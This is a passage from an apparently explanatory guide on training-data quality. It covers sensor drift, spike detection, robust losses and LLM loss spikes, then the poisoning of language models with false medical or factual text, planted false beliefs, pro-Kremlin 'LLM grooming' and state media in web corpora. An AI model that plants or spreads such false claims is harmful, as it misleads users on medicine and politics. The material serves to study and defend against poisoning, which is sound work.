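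The network in *LDAC-Net* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) standardises each stretch of readings, then uses the average and standard deviation it removed to put back as much of the level as helps. It also compares readings over several time gaps. On a task with 50 substances and six cheap gas sensors, it got 68.2% right, about 14 points better than the best model that used differences over a single fixed gap and over 30 points better than a standard network on raw readings. On a 62-sensor benchmark with strong long-term drift, it got 70.6%, against 62.6% for the next best model. Building tolerance into the model clearly helps, but the sensors still need checking because the network is wrong nearly a third of the time.

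A second approach is to train on data from many stages of the sensors' ageing. Warner and colleagues trained a network on all the batches before the one they tested, and its accuracy averaged 86.9% over batches 3 to 10. They then added a part that read a sequence of labelled samples from the earlier batches, so that the network could take account of how the sensors had been changing. This raised the average to 88.2%, and accuracy on the last batch rose from 73.7% to 76.3%. The gain is small compared with the gain from training on the earlier batches at all. Both versions also need labelled samples from every stage, so most of the work of recalibrating remains.

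Dong and colleagues try to avoid needing new labels. After some initial training on labelled data, their system labels each new sample with its own top-scoring answer and updates itself. In simulations of gradual drift, random drift, failing sensors and abrupt changes, it did better than versions without this updating or without the part that adapts the readings. However, a system that labels its own data can reinforce its mistakes once drift has made the readings for one gas resemble those for another. Their comparison on the three-year dataset doesn't show how often that happens, because they report only the gas that each method recognised best.

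Simulated errors need to resemble real ones. Drawing a new random error for every reading only adds noise, so the simulated gain and offset should stay fixed within a record and change between records. Attarha and Förster recommend combining gain, offset and noise when simulating faults, because real sensors seldom have just one of these errors. They were training programs to detect faulty sensors, but the advice applies equally here.

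For most teams, it makes sense to correct the errors they can measure, then train with simulated errors about as large as those that remain. If a greenhouse sensor is accurate to within 2 °C before calibration and 0.3 °C after it, the simulated offsets should be about 0.3 °C. Larger offsets would teach the model to disregard real temperature differences. Where no reference is available and the absolute value matters, as with the overheating alarm, a few labelled samples from each new sensor help more than any amount of simulated variety.

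## Finding and handling spikes

Calibration corrects errors that are always present, but a loose wire can still make a well-calibrated thermometer log 85 °C in a cool room. One reading like that can pull a model further off than hundreds of small errors. A real fire would produce the same reading, so it is easy to delete a valid one by mistake. When the loss spikes during language-model training, it is hard to tell whether the text caused it.

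### Outliers, spikes and stuck sensors

Three faults can look alike at first glance. In a room at about 20 °C, a faulty thermometer might log any of these:

| Readings (°C) | Fault | What gives it away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20.1, 20.3, 85.0, 20.2, 20.0 | Single outlier | A jump up and straight back |
| 20.1, 46.0, 85.0, 61.0, 20.2 | Spike | A fast change that lasts several readings |
| 20.1, 85.0, 85.0, 85.0, 85.0 | Stuck sensor | No variation at all |

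In *Sensor Faults*, Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan describe simple rules for finding such faults. One rule catches sudden jumps by flagging any reading that differs from the one before by more than a set rate of change. Another catches stuck sensors by flagging any stretch of readings whose standard deviation is zero. The stretch has to be long enough, since a thermometer that rounds to whole degrees may correctly show 20 for an hour. These rules can be very accurate, but only with well-chosen limits, so it helps to ask someone who knows how fast the quantity can change.

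They also applied their methods to four real sets of sensor data. Faults affected less than 0.01% of the readings in a six-month dataset and nearly 20% in a three-month one. Jumps in a single reading were rare, about one every two days in one dataset. Noisy and stuck sensors can spoil far more data because the fault lasts until someone notices it. In one dataset, these faults affected 15–35% of the readings.

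### Why the usual rule can miss the 85

A common rule flags any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean. It can miss a large spike because the spike itself increases the standard deviation. For example, the readings 20.1, 20.3, 19.9, 20.2 and 85.0 have a mean of 33.1 and a standard deviation of about 26, so the 85.0 is only two standard deviations from the mean and isn't flagged.

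This would happen with any extreme value. If one reading differs from n − 1 identical ones, its distance from the mean is always

√(n − 1) standard deviations

however extreme it is, and no reading in a group of n can be further out than that. The limit is 2 for five readings and 3 for ten, so the rule can never flag anything in a group of ten or fewer.

A better rule uses medians. The median of the five readings, the middle one in order of size, is 20.2. The readings' distances from it are 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0 and 64.8, and the median of those distances, called the *median absolute deviation* or MAD, is 0.1. Multiplying the MAD by about 1.48 gives 0.15, which is comparable to a standard deviation when the scatter is bell-shaped. The 85 is more than 400 of these units from the median, while the furthest good reading, 19.9, is about 2 units away.

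For a long recording, a program can apply the rule to a sliding window, such as the 11 readings centred on each one. The median stays among the good readings as long as they outnumber the bad ones, so this window works with up to five bad readings. If a spike lasts six readings, the median falls among the bad ones and the good readings look like outliers. The window should therefore be more than twice as long as the longest spike the team expects.

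The MAD also needs a lower limit, such as the sensor's stated error. If more than half the readings in a window are identical, the MAD is zero, and the rule would flag even a change of a tenth of a degree. The rule also won't detect slow drift, because the window moves with it.

### Squared and absolute error

The mean and the median also describe what a model learns from the five readings under two different losses. Start the one-parameter temperature model at w = 20.2. With squared error, the gradient from each reading is

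2 × (w − reading)

which is −129.6 for the 85. The gradients from the other four readings have sizes of 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0, so the 85 decides almost alone which way w moves and how far. Training raises w to the mean, 33.1.

With absolute error, the loss is the plain distance between w and the reading. Its gradient is +1 when the prediction is too high and −1 when it is too low, whatever the distance. At 20.2, two readings lie below and two above, so their gradients cancel and w stays at the median. Changing the 85 to 850 would make no difference. (A common compromise, the Huber loss, uses squared error for small misses and absolute error for large ones.)

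A loss that limits the influence of extreme values in this way is called *robust*. It protects the model against wrong answers in the training data but not against wrong inputs. That matters in forecasting, where the reading the model must predict in one example is part of the input in the next.

### How many anomalies a forecasting model tolerates

Cheng, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *RobustTSF*, measured the effect using records of electricity use and road traffic. They damaged 10% or 30% of the training readings by adding a fixed amount, substituting a fixed value (as when a dead sensor reports zero), or adding a large random error. They trained a small neural network to predict the next reading from the previous 16, and tested it on clean data. The table gives the network's average error on the traffic data when they substituted a fixed value, in standard deviations of the data.

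| Training method | No added anomalies | 10% | 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | 0.196 | 0.268 | 0.446 |
| Absolute error | 0.194 | 0.266 | 0.295 |
| Replace suspect readings with a model's predictions, then retrain | 0.189 | 0.221 | 0.280 |
| RobustTSF | 0.185 | 0.200 | 0.243 |

Switching to absolute error made almost no difference with 10% anomalies, but with 30% it cut the error by a third. The other two kinds of anomaly did less damage. Across both datasets and all three kinds, 10% anomalies raised the error of the squared-error model by 3% to 37%.

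Cheng and colleagues also proved that absolute error resists the first two kinds of anomaly if they affect fewer than half of the answers. When the prediction lies between the right value and the wrong one, a step towards one is an equal step away from the other. Because the right values are more numerous, moving towards them reduces the total error. Large random errors centred on the true value cancel out under either loss, given enough data. But the proof assumes clean inputs, which is one reason the absolute-error model still got worse.

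The RobustTSF paper tested how the position of anomalies in the input affects forecasts, keeping the answers clean. Adding a fixed amount to 20% of the input readings left the error on the electricity data at 0.182 when the affected readings were at the start of the input, but raised it to 0.219 when they were at the end, just before the value to be predicted. The paper's method builds on this result. It fits a smooth trend to the data, drops the training examples whose latest readings lie far from the trend, and trains on the rest with absolute error.

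Anomalies that came in runs, like Ni's spikes, did the most harm when models were trained with squared error. When each bad reading had a 90% chance of being followed by another close to it, the error on the electricity data was 0.479 after training with squared error and 0.206 after training with absolute error. At a 10% chance, the two results were almost equal. The long runs meant that about three-quarters of all readings were bad, so the amount of bad data accounts for part of the difference.

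These scores overstate how well every method performs, because each comes from the best of 30 passes through the data, chosen using the clean test set. A team with only contaminated data can't choose that way. After the last pass, absolute error was sometimes no better than squared error. On the electricity data with a fixed amount added to 10% of readings, absolute error scored 0.223 and squared error scored 0.219.

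In *Accurate and Efficient Multivariate Time Series Forecasting via Offline Clustering*, Niu, Deng and colleagues (2025) replaced a growing share of the training readings with outliers to find the point at which accuracy falls. The error of PatchTST, a widely used forecasting model, jumped at about 6% outliers. The error of their own model, FOCUS, didn't jump until about 10%, which they attribute to its matching each stretch of data to the nearest of a few typical patterns. Neither 6% nor 10% is necessarily a safe level for other data, because the damage in the earlier study varied greatly with the dataset and the kind of anomaly.

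### Repeated text and loss spikes

The Allen Institute for AI ran into frequent loss spikes with an early version of its open language model OLMo, and investigated them before training its successor. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of the batches where spikes occurred contained long sequences of the same few tokens repeated over and over.

However, these sequences did not consistently cause spikes. The same sequence could cause a spike in a large model but not in a smaller one trained on the same data, or with the data in one order but not after reshuffling. The sequences also appeared in batches that caused no spikes.

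Walsh and colleagues still chose to remove them. Their filter drops any document in which a sequence of 1 to 13 tokens repeats at least 32 times. It would drop a page on which a broken script printed "loading" 40 times, but keep a song whose chorus repeats four times. The training program also looks for these sequences as it loads the data and *masks* them, so that the model reads the tokens but they don't count towards the loss. In a comparison of two training runs, masking removed many, but not all, of the spikes in gradient size. It had no effect on the gradient's slow growth during training, which had accompanied more frequent spikes.

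In a test designed to produce spikes quickly, setting the model's initial parameters differently eliminated the loss spikes and cut the share of steps with an extreme gradient (seven standard deviations or more from the average of the last 1,000 steps) from 0.40% to 0.03%.

The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the very start of training to similar text with very little variety, such as a single token repeated through the whole input. The model also had spikes at regular intervals. Its data pipeline sorted texts by a hash of their content, which put duplicates at the same position in each file, so they reached the model in clumps. Removing duplicates or shuffling the data after sorting can prevent this.

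### When the text isn't the cause

The strongest evidence against blaming the data for spikes comes from Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*. They trained models with 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters at high learning rates to induce spikes. In one spike, the worst prediction was for the end of the word "Commandery", in an ordinary-looking passage about a war commemoration. The loss on that token was 610, compared with about 11 for a random guess from the whole vocabulary. Replacing the token before it with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7.

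Skipping the batches that set off spikes only delayed the next spike by a few steps, even when the researchers also restored the *optimizer state*, the running averages of past gradients that help set the size of each step. Adding adjustable scaling factors to the model's normalisation layers, which keep its internal signals in a steady range, removed the spikes in all five pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair had the same random starting conditions. The study's high learning rates are a weakness, and Chen and colleagues accept that the findings may not fully transfer to larger models.

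Spikes can also come from the training program. *COPUS* (2026) describes spikes that occur when the batch size goes up. The learning rate rises with it, but the optimizer's averages still reflect the earlier gradients, so a few steps are too large. The paper also reports that Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model had roughly 20 spikes during training. Each time, its developers went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch that seemed responsible. But according to Chen and colleagues, the PaLM team found that replaying the same batches from other saved copies of the model didn't reproduce the spikes.

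### Skipping, retrying and rolling back

If a batch causes a spike only in combination with the model's state at that moment, discarding it wastes good text. Ant Group's Ling team designed its method, described in *Every FLOP Counts* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), to avoid this. The paper separates narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can lower test results to nearly random levels. When the program detects a spike, it skips the update, keeps the data, and mixes it into later batches at random. If the spike persists, the program lowers the learning rate for that step.

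The paper reports no wide spikes and no breakdown in training for a model with 290 billion parameters. A plot shows lower training loss with skipping and retrying than without it, but the paper gives no figure for the improvement. The team also used other stabilising techniques, so the smooth run can't be credited to this method alone.

The program in *OPEN-1B* (2026) scales down any gradient whose norm (overall size) exceeds 1, and skips five updates if the norm exceeds 5. Only two batches in the whole run, with norms of 5.78 and 6.88, triggered a skip. Scaling a gradient down limits how far a bad batch can move the model, but doesn't change the direction in which it moves it.

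Many spikes do no lasting damage. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes two models trained on a mixture of text, biological sequences and molecular structures. The loss on held-out data was essentially the same for copies of the models saved before and after each prominent spike. The researchers suspect that the variety of the data caused the spikes. If so, filtering out the batches where they occurred would have removed some of the material the models were meant to learn.

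It is hard to step in before a spike. Walsh and colleagues noticed that jumps in the gradient norm often came before jumps in the loss, but in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers the training of a model with 375 billion parameters, the norm gave a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike. Even then, a rise of one standard deviation in the log of the norm slightly less than doubled the odds of a spike, turning a chance of 1 in 1,000 into about 1 in 530. Such a weak, late signal could help an automatic rule but not a person watching a graph.

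When the loss spikes, a team can start by waiting a few steps to see whether it recovers. If it does, the team can check the held-out loss to see whether the spike left the model worse. If it doesn't, the team can rerun the same batch from a copy of the model saved before the spike, then from an older copy. If the batch causes a spike from both copies, it is worth checking for repeated or garbled text. If it causes a spike from only one, the learning rate and the model's design are more likely causes. The team can rerun and inspect the batch only if the training program records which examples went into it.

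### Fault or real event

Sharma and colleagues point out that without the true values, a "fault" is only a deviation from what someone expected. A power company with three years of hourly demand data might find one hour at zero and four afternoons at nearly double the usual level. A dead meter probably caused the zero and heatwaves probably caused the high afternoons, but a rule based on the MAD would flag all five.

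Some spikes must be errors because they are physically impossible, such as a room warming by 65 °C in one second and cooling again in the next. A spike's shape can also help distinguish a real event from a fault, since a crowd arriving at a stadium raises the readings over several minutes, whereas a loose wire changes them at once. Outside records such as weather archives, holiday calendars and earthquake catalogues can confirm an event long after it happened.

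Neighbouring sensors are often the best evidence of whether a spike is real. Sharma and colleagues found no correlation between faults in different places. If two sensors each give a false spike in one minute every two days, and the faults are independent, their false spikes will fall in the same minute only about once in 16 years. Two sensors that spike together have therefore almost certainly recorded something real, unless a power supply or logging program they share has failed.

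### Deleting, capping, labelling or a robust loss

Deletion suits readings that are certainly wrong, such as the zero from the dead meter, because it leaves no false value in the data. In a time series it also leaves a gap, and a model that treats the readings on either side as consecutive will learn a jump that never happened. Dropping every training example that contains the bad reading avoids this but loses some good data.

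Deleting real events is the greater danger. A model trained without the four heatwaves has no examples of demand doubling, so it will probably forecast ordinary demand during the fifth. Some models are built to detect extreme events, and an earthquake detector trained on data with every violent movement removed learns only what quiet ground looks like. Testing may not reveal the problem, because if the team cleans the test set with the same rule, the heatwaves disappear from it too and the score improves. The forecasting experiments above can't measure this harm, because all the anomalies the researchers added were faults.

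Capping replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. Capping the 85 at three scaled MADs above the median turns it into 20.6, which brings the mean of the five readings back to 20.2. Capping preserves some evidence of an unusual event for the model to learn from, and it limits the damage one undetected fault can do. But it understates real events. If demand reached 1,500 megawatts in a heatwave and the team capped it at 1,200, the model will learn to plan 300 megawatts too few. A cap at a physical limit, such as the most the network can carry, removes impossible values without changing real surges.

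Labelling keeps the reading and adds a column that explains it, such as "heatwave" or "meter offline". The model can then learn one rule for normal days and another for hot ones, and the team can still treat the reading differently later. The label must be something the company will know when it makes a forecast. A temperature forecast qualifies, but a column filled in after the surge would make the model look good in tests and be useless in practice. Four heatwaves also give the model very few examples to learn from.

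A robust loss saves the team from judging each reading, which is useful when there are millions of them, but it plays down real extremes as well as faults. Suppose a shop sells 20 umbrellas on nine days out of ten and 100 on the tenth, when it rains. Trained with absolute error, a model without weather data predicts 20 every day, and the shop runs out whenever it rains. Trained with squared error, it predicts 28, which matches average sales but not the sales on any single day. If the model also receives the rain forecast, either loss can lead it to predict 20 on dry days and 100 on wet ones. Robust losses are therefore safest when the input contains information that helps predict the extremes.

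Chen and colleagues also tried masking only the text tokens with extremely high loss. Masking as few as 0.2% of tokens removed the major spikes, but the model learned less well overall, probably because some of the tokens it predicted worst were good text that it hadn't learned yet. Walsh and colleagues' filter avoids much of that problem because it looks for repetition, which a program can detect without using the model's loss.

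For most sensor data, a sensible order is to keep an untouched copy, delete only values that are impossible or confirmed as faults, label the events that someone can explain, and use a robust loss for the remaining spikes. The team should also set aside some confirmed real events, uncleaned, as a separate test set. If cleaning the training data lowers the error on ordinary days but raises it on those events, the filter has been deleting data the model needs.

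## Screening for false, misleading and maliciously shared information

False text is harder to detect than a faulty thermometer, which staff can check against one nearby. A false sentence can be well written, plausible and repeated on many websites, so staff have to check it against evidence outside the text. Because this takes time, it helps to know first how false text changes a model and where the damage appears.

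### Why a model learns false claims

The loss takes no account of whether a sentence is true, so a model learns a false claim in the same way as a true one. Suppose 100 training passages give a temperature for baking a cake. Ninety say 350 °F, which is correct, and ten say 450 °F. If the model gives "450" a probability p and "350" the rest, its average loss on that word is

−0.1 × ln(p) − 0.9 × ln(1 − p)

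The loss is lowest, at about 0.33, when the model gives the wrong temperature a probability of 0.1, the share of passages with the error. A model that gave it a probability of only 0.001 would have a loss of about 0.69, so training would push the model back towards the error.

A chatbot that always picks the most probable word would still answer 350 every time. One that picks words at random according to their probabilities would answer 450 about one time in ten. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that models settle conflicts in their training data by how often each claim appears, or by favouring sources that look trustworthy. Neither method helps if every passage on a subject contains the same false claim.

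The important figure is therefore the falsehood's share of the text on its subject. If 0.01% of a dataset is about vaccines and 0.001% is false claims about vaccines, a tenth of the training text about vaccines is false.

### Small doses of medical falsehood

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Clinicians judged passages that the models wrote, without knowing which model had written each one. NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm.

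Standard medical benchmarks did not detect the damage, because a model can answer nearly all of a benchmark's fixed questions correctly and still give dangerous advice on one topic. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports a similar result. Researchers changed 1.1% of a model's weights directly to insert wrong biomedical facts. They tested 1,025 such facts, and the model still did as well on other biomedical tasks. This attack requires access to the model itself, so it does not show how much false text it takes to cause harm.

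### How firmly a model keeps a planted fact

Slocum and colleagues studied what happens after a model learns a falsehood. They used 24 false claims, ranging from recent events that never happened to the idea that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on the mixture.

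The trained models applied most of the false facts in tasks that depended on them only indirectly. To test the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F, for instance, the researchers asked the models for software to run a smart oven. Telling a model that someone had just trained it on something false lowered its agreement with the claim only slightly. The models also stuck to most claims through a four-turn argument with another model, but they often dropped claims that the researchers had only put in the prompt. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, noted that 350 °F was the common advice but still chose 450 °F.

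Absurd claims were less firmly implanted. The model trained on the gravity documents used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Simple classifiers trained on a smaller model's internal activity could also distinguish most planted falsehoods from true facts, but they failed on the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended.

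Plausible errors are therefore the most worth catching before training, because they are the hardest to detect in a trained model or correct by arguing with it. However, half of the fine-tuning text in this experiment supported a single claim. A stray error in a web crawl would influence a model much less.

### Right answers and wrong decisions

Asking a model about a falsehood is the obvious way to check whether it has learned it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether a model's answer to a direct question predicts its decisions that depend on the same fact. Their false training text needed no trigger, unlike the backdoors described in a later section.

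Researchers continued training eight models on short statements about countries and their capitals. For some countries, one copy of each model received extra false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and a matched control received true ones in the same places. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the true and false capitals as endings to sentences such as "The capital of France is".

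The decision came from a game called *Guess the Capital*. A board shows eight city cards, including the true capital, the false one and six others. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", without seeing the board. A simple program then picks the card that best fits the answers. Any two cards should produce different answers to exactly four of the seven questions, so one mistake doesn't change the result. For Berlin, the false capital, to beat Paris, the model must favour Berlin on at least three of the four questions that separate them, or on two if a tie-break goes Berlin's way. The program is the same for every model, so any difference between the models' choices must come from their answers.

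The table shows the results after 1,000 extra statements per country.

| Model | Preferred the false capital when asked directly | Game chose the false capital: true → false training | Game chose the true capital: true → false training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
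| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The false capital won almost every direct comparison, but the game chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. This increase understates the damage, because the share of correct choices fell by as much as 26.4 points. Many of the new errors were cities other than the false capital. A model that gives some answers fitting Paris and others fitting Berlin can lead the game to choose a third city.

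Direct questions also failed to reveal some of the damage. After 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, though the false statements had weakened that preference. Those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of 18 in the next size up. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way on only about 3 and 1.5 boards.

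A broad benchmark helped even less. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions across many subjects, a model trained on false capitals scored 4.39 points below its starting point but only 0.31 points below the matched control, so almost all of the drop came from the extra training, whether the facts in it were true or false.

These doses were also far higher than in a typical web crawl. False statements made up about 35% of the two smallest models' training text, so the percentages are a poor estimate of a normal dataset's effect. The mismatch between answers and decisions is the more useful finding, since it appeared in all eight models.

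### Retraining on the truth

Tian and Rizoiu then tried two repairs. Further training without any statements about the affected countries didn't remove the falsehoods. In one test, the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the true statements corrected the direct answers. Models whose false statements had *replaced* the true ones again preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons. But these models then chose the right card on only 10.8% of boards, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Clean models given the same retraining chose correctly on 88.4%.

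Retraining made the poisoned models worse. Before it, they had chosen the right card on 81% to 93.5% of boards. The retrained models hadn't gone back to the false capital, which they chose on only 25 of 825 boards. Their yes-or-no answers had become almost random. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions for which that was correct and to 49.0% of the others. The experiment doesn't explain why.

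The effect was much milder when the false statements were *added* to the true ones. Retraining brought the preference for the true capital to 98.8%, and the right card was chosen in the game on 82.7% of boards, compared with 88.8% before. Most false claims on the web appear alongside correct ones, so this case is probably closer to ordinary training data.

The evidence for the severe failure comes from three runs of one 1.5-billion-parameter model on one type of fact. The researchers started with nine combinations of model and fact but dropped six because clean models couldn't play the game well enough. In two of the other three, retraining also damaged clean models. This is too little evidence to conclude that correcting a model usually ruins its decisions, but a team that corrects one should test it on tasks that use the fact as well as on questions about it.

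### The story outlasts the number

Real misinformation usually combines several claims, and a model trained on it can learn some of them but not others. In January 2020, during Australia's bushfires, Facebook posts said that police had arrested 183 arsonists in New South Wales. The police had reported taking legal action, which included cautions, against 183 people, 24 of whom were charged over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose.

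Tian and Rizoiu trained a small model on 100 passages based on the misleading posts, which made up 1.76% of the training text. They trained other copies on corrected versions or neutral text. They did three runs of each, asking 12 questions about the fires in each run, ten of which didn't mention arson. After training on the misleading passages, 15 of 36 answers included the claim that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected versions and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others gave 13 or 133, so an audit that searched for "183" would have missed more than half.

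The researchers separated the two errors by writing new passages that varied either the number or the legal wording. With the correct number, 24, but the wrong wording, "arrests for arson", 58.3% of answers contained false claims about arrests. With the correct wording but the wrong number, 183, no answers contained false claims about arrests, though 41.7% contained the wrong number.

The wrong number, 183, also kept affecting decisions after the models had mostly stopped repeating it. The researchers asked for the number of people charged and checked whether it passed 50 or 100, which the true figure doesn't. As training went on, replies giving exactly 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, but wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Some of the errors didn't come from the posts, since models trained on neutral text ended with 68 wrong decisions. Models trained on the corrected posts ended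 with 48.

This suggests screening should look for the relation a passage asserts, such as "arrested for arson", as well as known false figures. The evidence covers one family of claims and one small model, but a keyword filter is a weak defence in any case because anyone who retells a story can change the number.

### Training or web search

A false claim can also reach a chatbot's answer without being in its training data. Many chatbots use *retrieval*, which means they look up documents when someone asks a question, often by web search. If the search finds a false article, the chatbot may repeat its claims. Cleaning the training data won't prevent that, and removing the article from search results won't remove a falsehood the model learned in training.

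Models also give up false claims in a prompt, where search results go, more easily than those learned in training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept any facts in their instructions. They accepted these facts more readily than an ordinary model did, but gave them up under repeated challenge more easily than models fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about the same kind of fact. Correct information in the prompt can override a learned falsehood. When Tian and Rizoiu gave their bushfire models the correct legal categories, none of the 12 answers mentioned arson arrests, although three still gave a wrong number of charges.

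The best-known evidence about propaganda and chatbots concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to DW, some have only around 1,000 visitors a month. Because the network publishes millions of articles a year for so few readers, researchers suspected that its articles were written for machines. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, calls this tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM means large language model).

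*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) is a March 2025 audit for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. It tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims spread by a Moscow-based network, and they repeated the claims in about 33% of answers. Another 48.2% of answers identified the claim as disinformation and 18.2% were inconclusive, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Sadeghi and Blachez describe the network's target as the chatbots' "retrieved data", and the 33% figure doesn't show that any model learned the claims in training.

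Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, replied that such answers reflect gaps in coverage rather than manipulation. A *data void* is a topic on which a search finds few reliable sources, leaving a chatbot with whatever propagandists wrote. The researchers put 13 questions about Kremlin-linked stories to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. According to the University of Technology Sydney (2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited Kremlin-linked sites.

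The two audits used different questions and chatbots, so the gap between 33% and 5% doesn't show that either is wrong. NewsGuard's questions came from claims the network was known to promote, which makes a high rate more likely. Thirteen questions are also too few to establish how chatbots behave in general. Neither audit shows whether a claim came from training data, because a chatbot that can search may have found it that way.

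A larger study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Latvia, published it in November 2026. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest went to open Russian state media and institutions. The share of answers citing hostile sources didn't rise as the election approached, which the researchers think suggests that search practices matter more than a coordinated campaign. The answers were generally factual, so a citation to a hostile source didn't necessarily mean the answer was false. The study counted citations, so it measures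 retrieval and can't show what the models learned in training.

Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately used questions about data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers. Mistral stated the claims it repeated as fact 48% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude. One question asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which the organisation says hadn't happened. The researchers asked Mistral eight times and got a different answer each time, ranging from a denial to a flat statement that Russia had taken it. The Russian reports dated from July 2026 and Claude said it had found them by searching, so this claim almost certainly came through retrieval.

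The same researchers blocked 191 sites from Claude's search. The block reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. But 10 answers agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to be meaningful. Other sites may have carried the same claims, as happens when a network republishes its material widely.

The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbot users in the European Union receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. It multiplies estimates of how many people use chatbots for news, how much of that use concerns Ukraine and how many questions they ask per visit, then applies an 18% rate of Russian influence. That rate comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, another research organisation, which used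 its own test questions, so the rate for people's real questions may differ. The estimate includes Russian-influenced answers whether the claims came from training data or search.

A developer can test whether a model's false claim comes from search or from its training data by asking the same questions with search turned off. If the claim disappears, search was supplying it. If it remains, the developer can look for it in the training data and compare the model with a matched control.

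### State media in training data

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text used to train models, for wording that matched media scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found it in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of the total, but in up to 24% of documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

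The researchers then continued training Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on this kind of text. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Full pretraining would dilute these documents far more, so the experiment shows that the text can shift a model, but not how far it has shifted commercial ones. In a separate test of commercial models, nine people rated answers without knowing which language the question was in. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. This is consistent with an effect from such text in the training data, although other differences between Chinese and English text could contribute.

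*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) shows that the amount of state media in web text varies greatly by language. In 2025 it made up 0.19% of pages in a widely used English web collection, but 17.8% of pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025, mostly because independent publishers began blocking web crawlers while the controlled outlets did so much less. Respecting publishers' wishes can therefore leave a dataset with a worse mix of sources.

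None of the chatbot audits looked for Pravda articles in a training dataset, but Pravda's claims could plausibly get into one through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors steadily cited Pravda sites. Developers train heavily on Wikipedia, so a claim repeated in one of its articles can get into training data even if a filter blocks every Pravda address. Text can also be planted through public comments on ordinary websites, which the section on screening for poison covers.

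### True information that does harm

Fact-checking doesn't catch malinformation, because the information is genuine. The harm comes either from disclosing something private or from using true facts selectively.

Models sometimes repeat their training data, so they can disclose information it contains. Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from Chinese state media, and the models completed 3–10% of them word for word or nearly so. The models completed phrases from the general web at similar or lower rates. A phone number on a personal page is also text to predict, so a model can lower its loss by memorising it.

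*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages trained at Tilde, a Latvian company. The team replaced email addresses and phone, bank account, credit card and national identity numbers with invented ones. They also limited each document to about 2.5 appearances in training, because earlier research found that memorisation becomes more likely at three or four.

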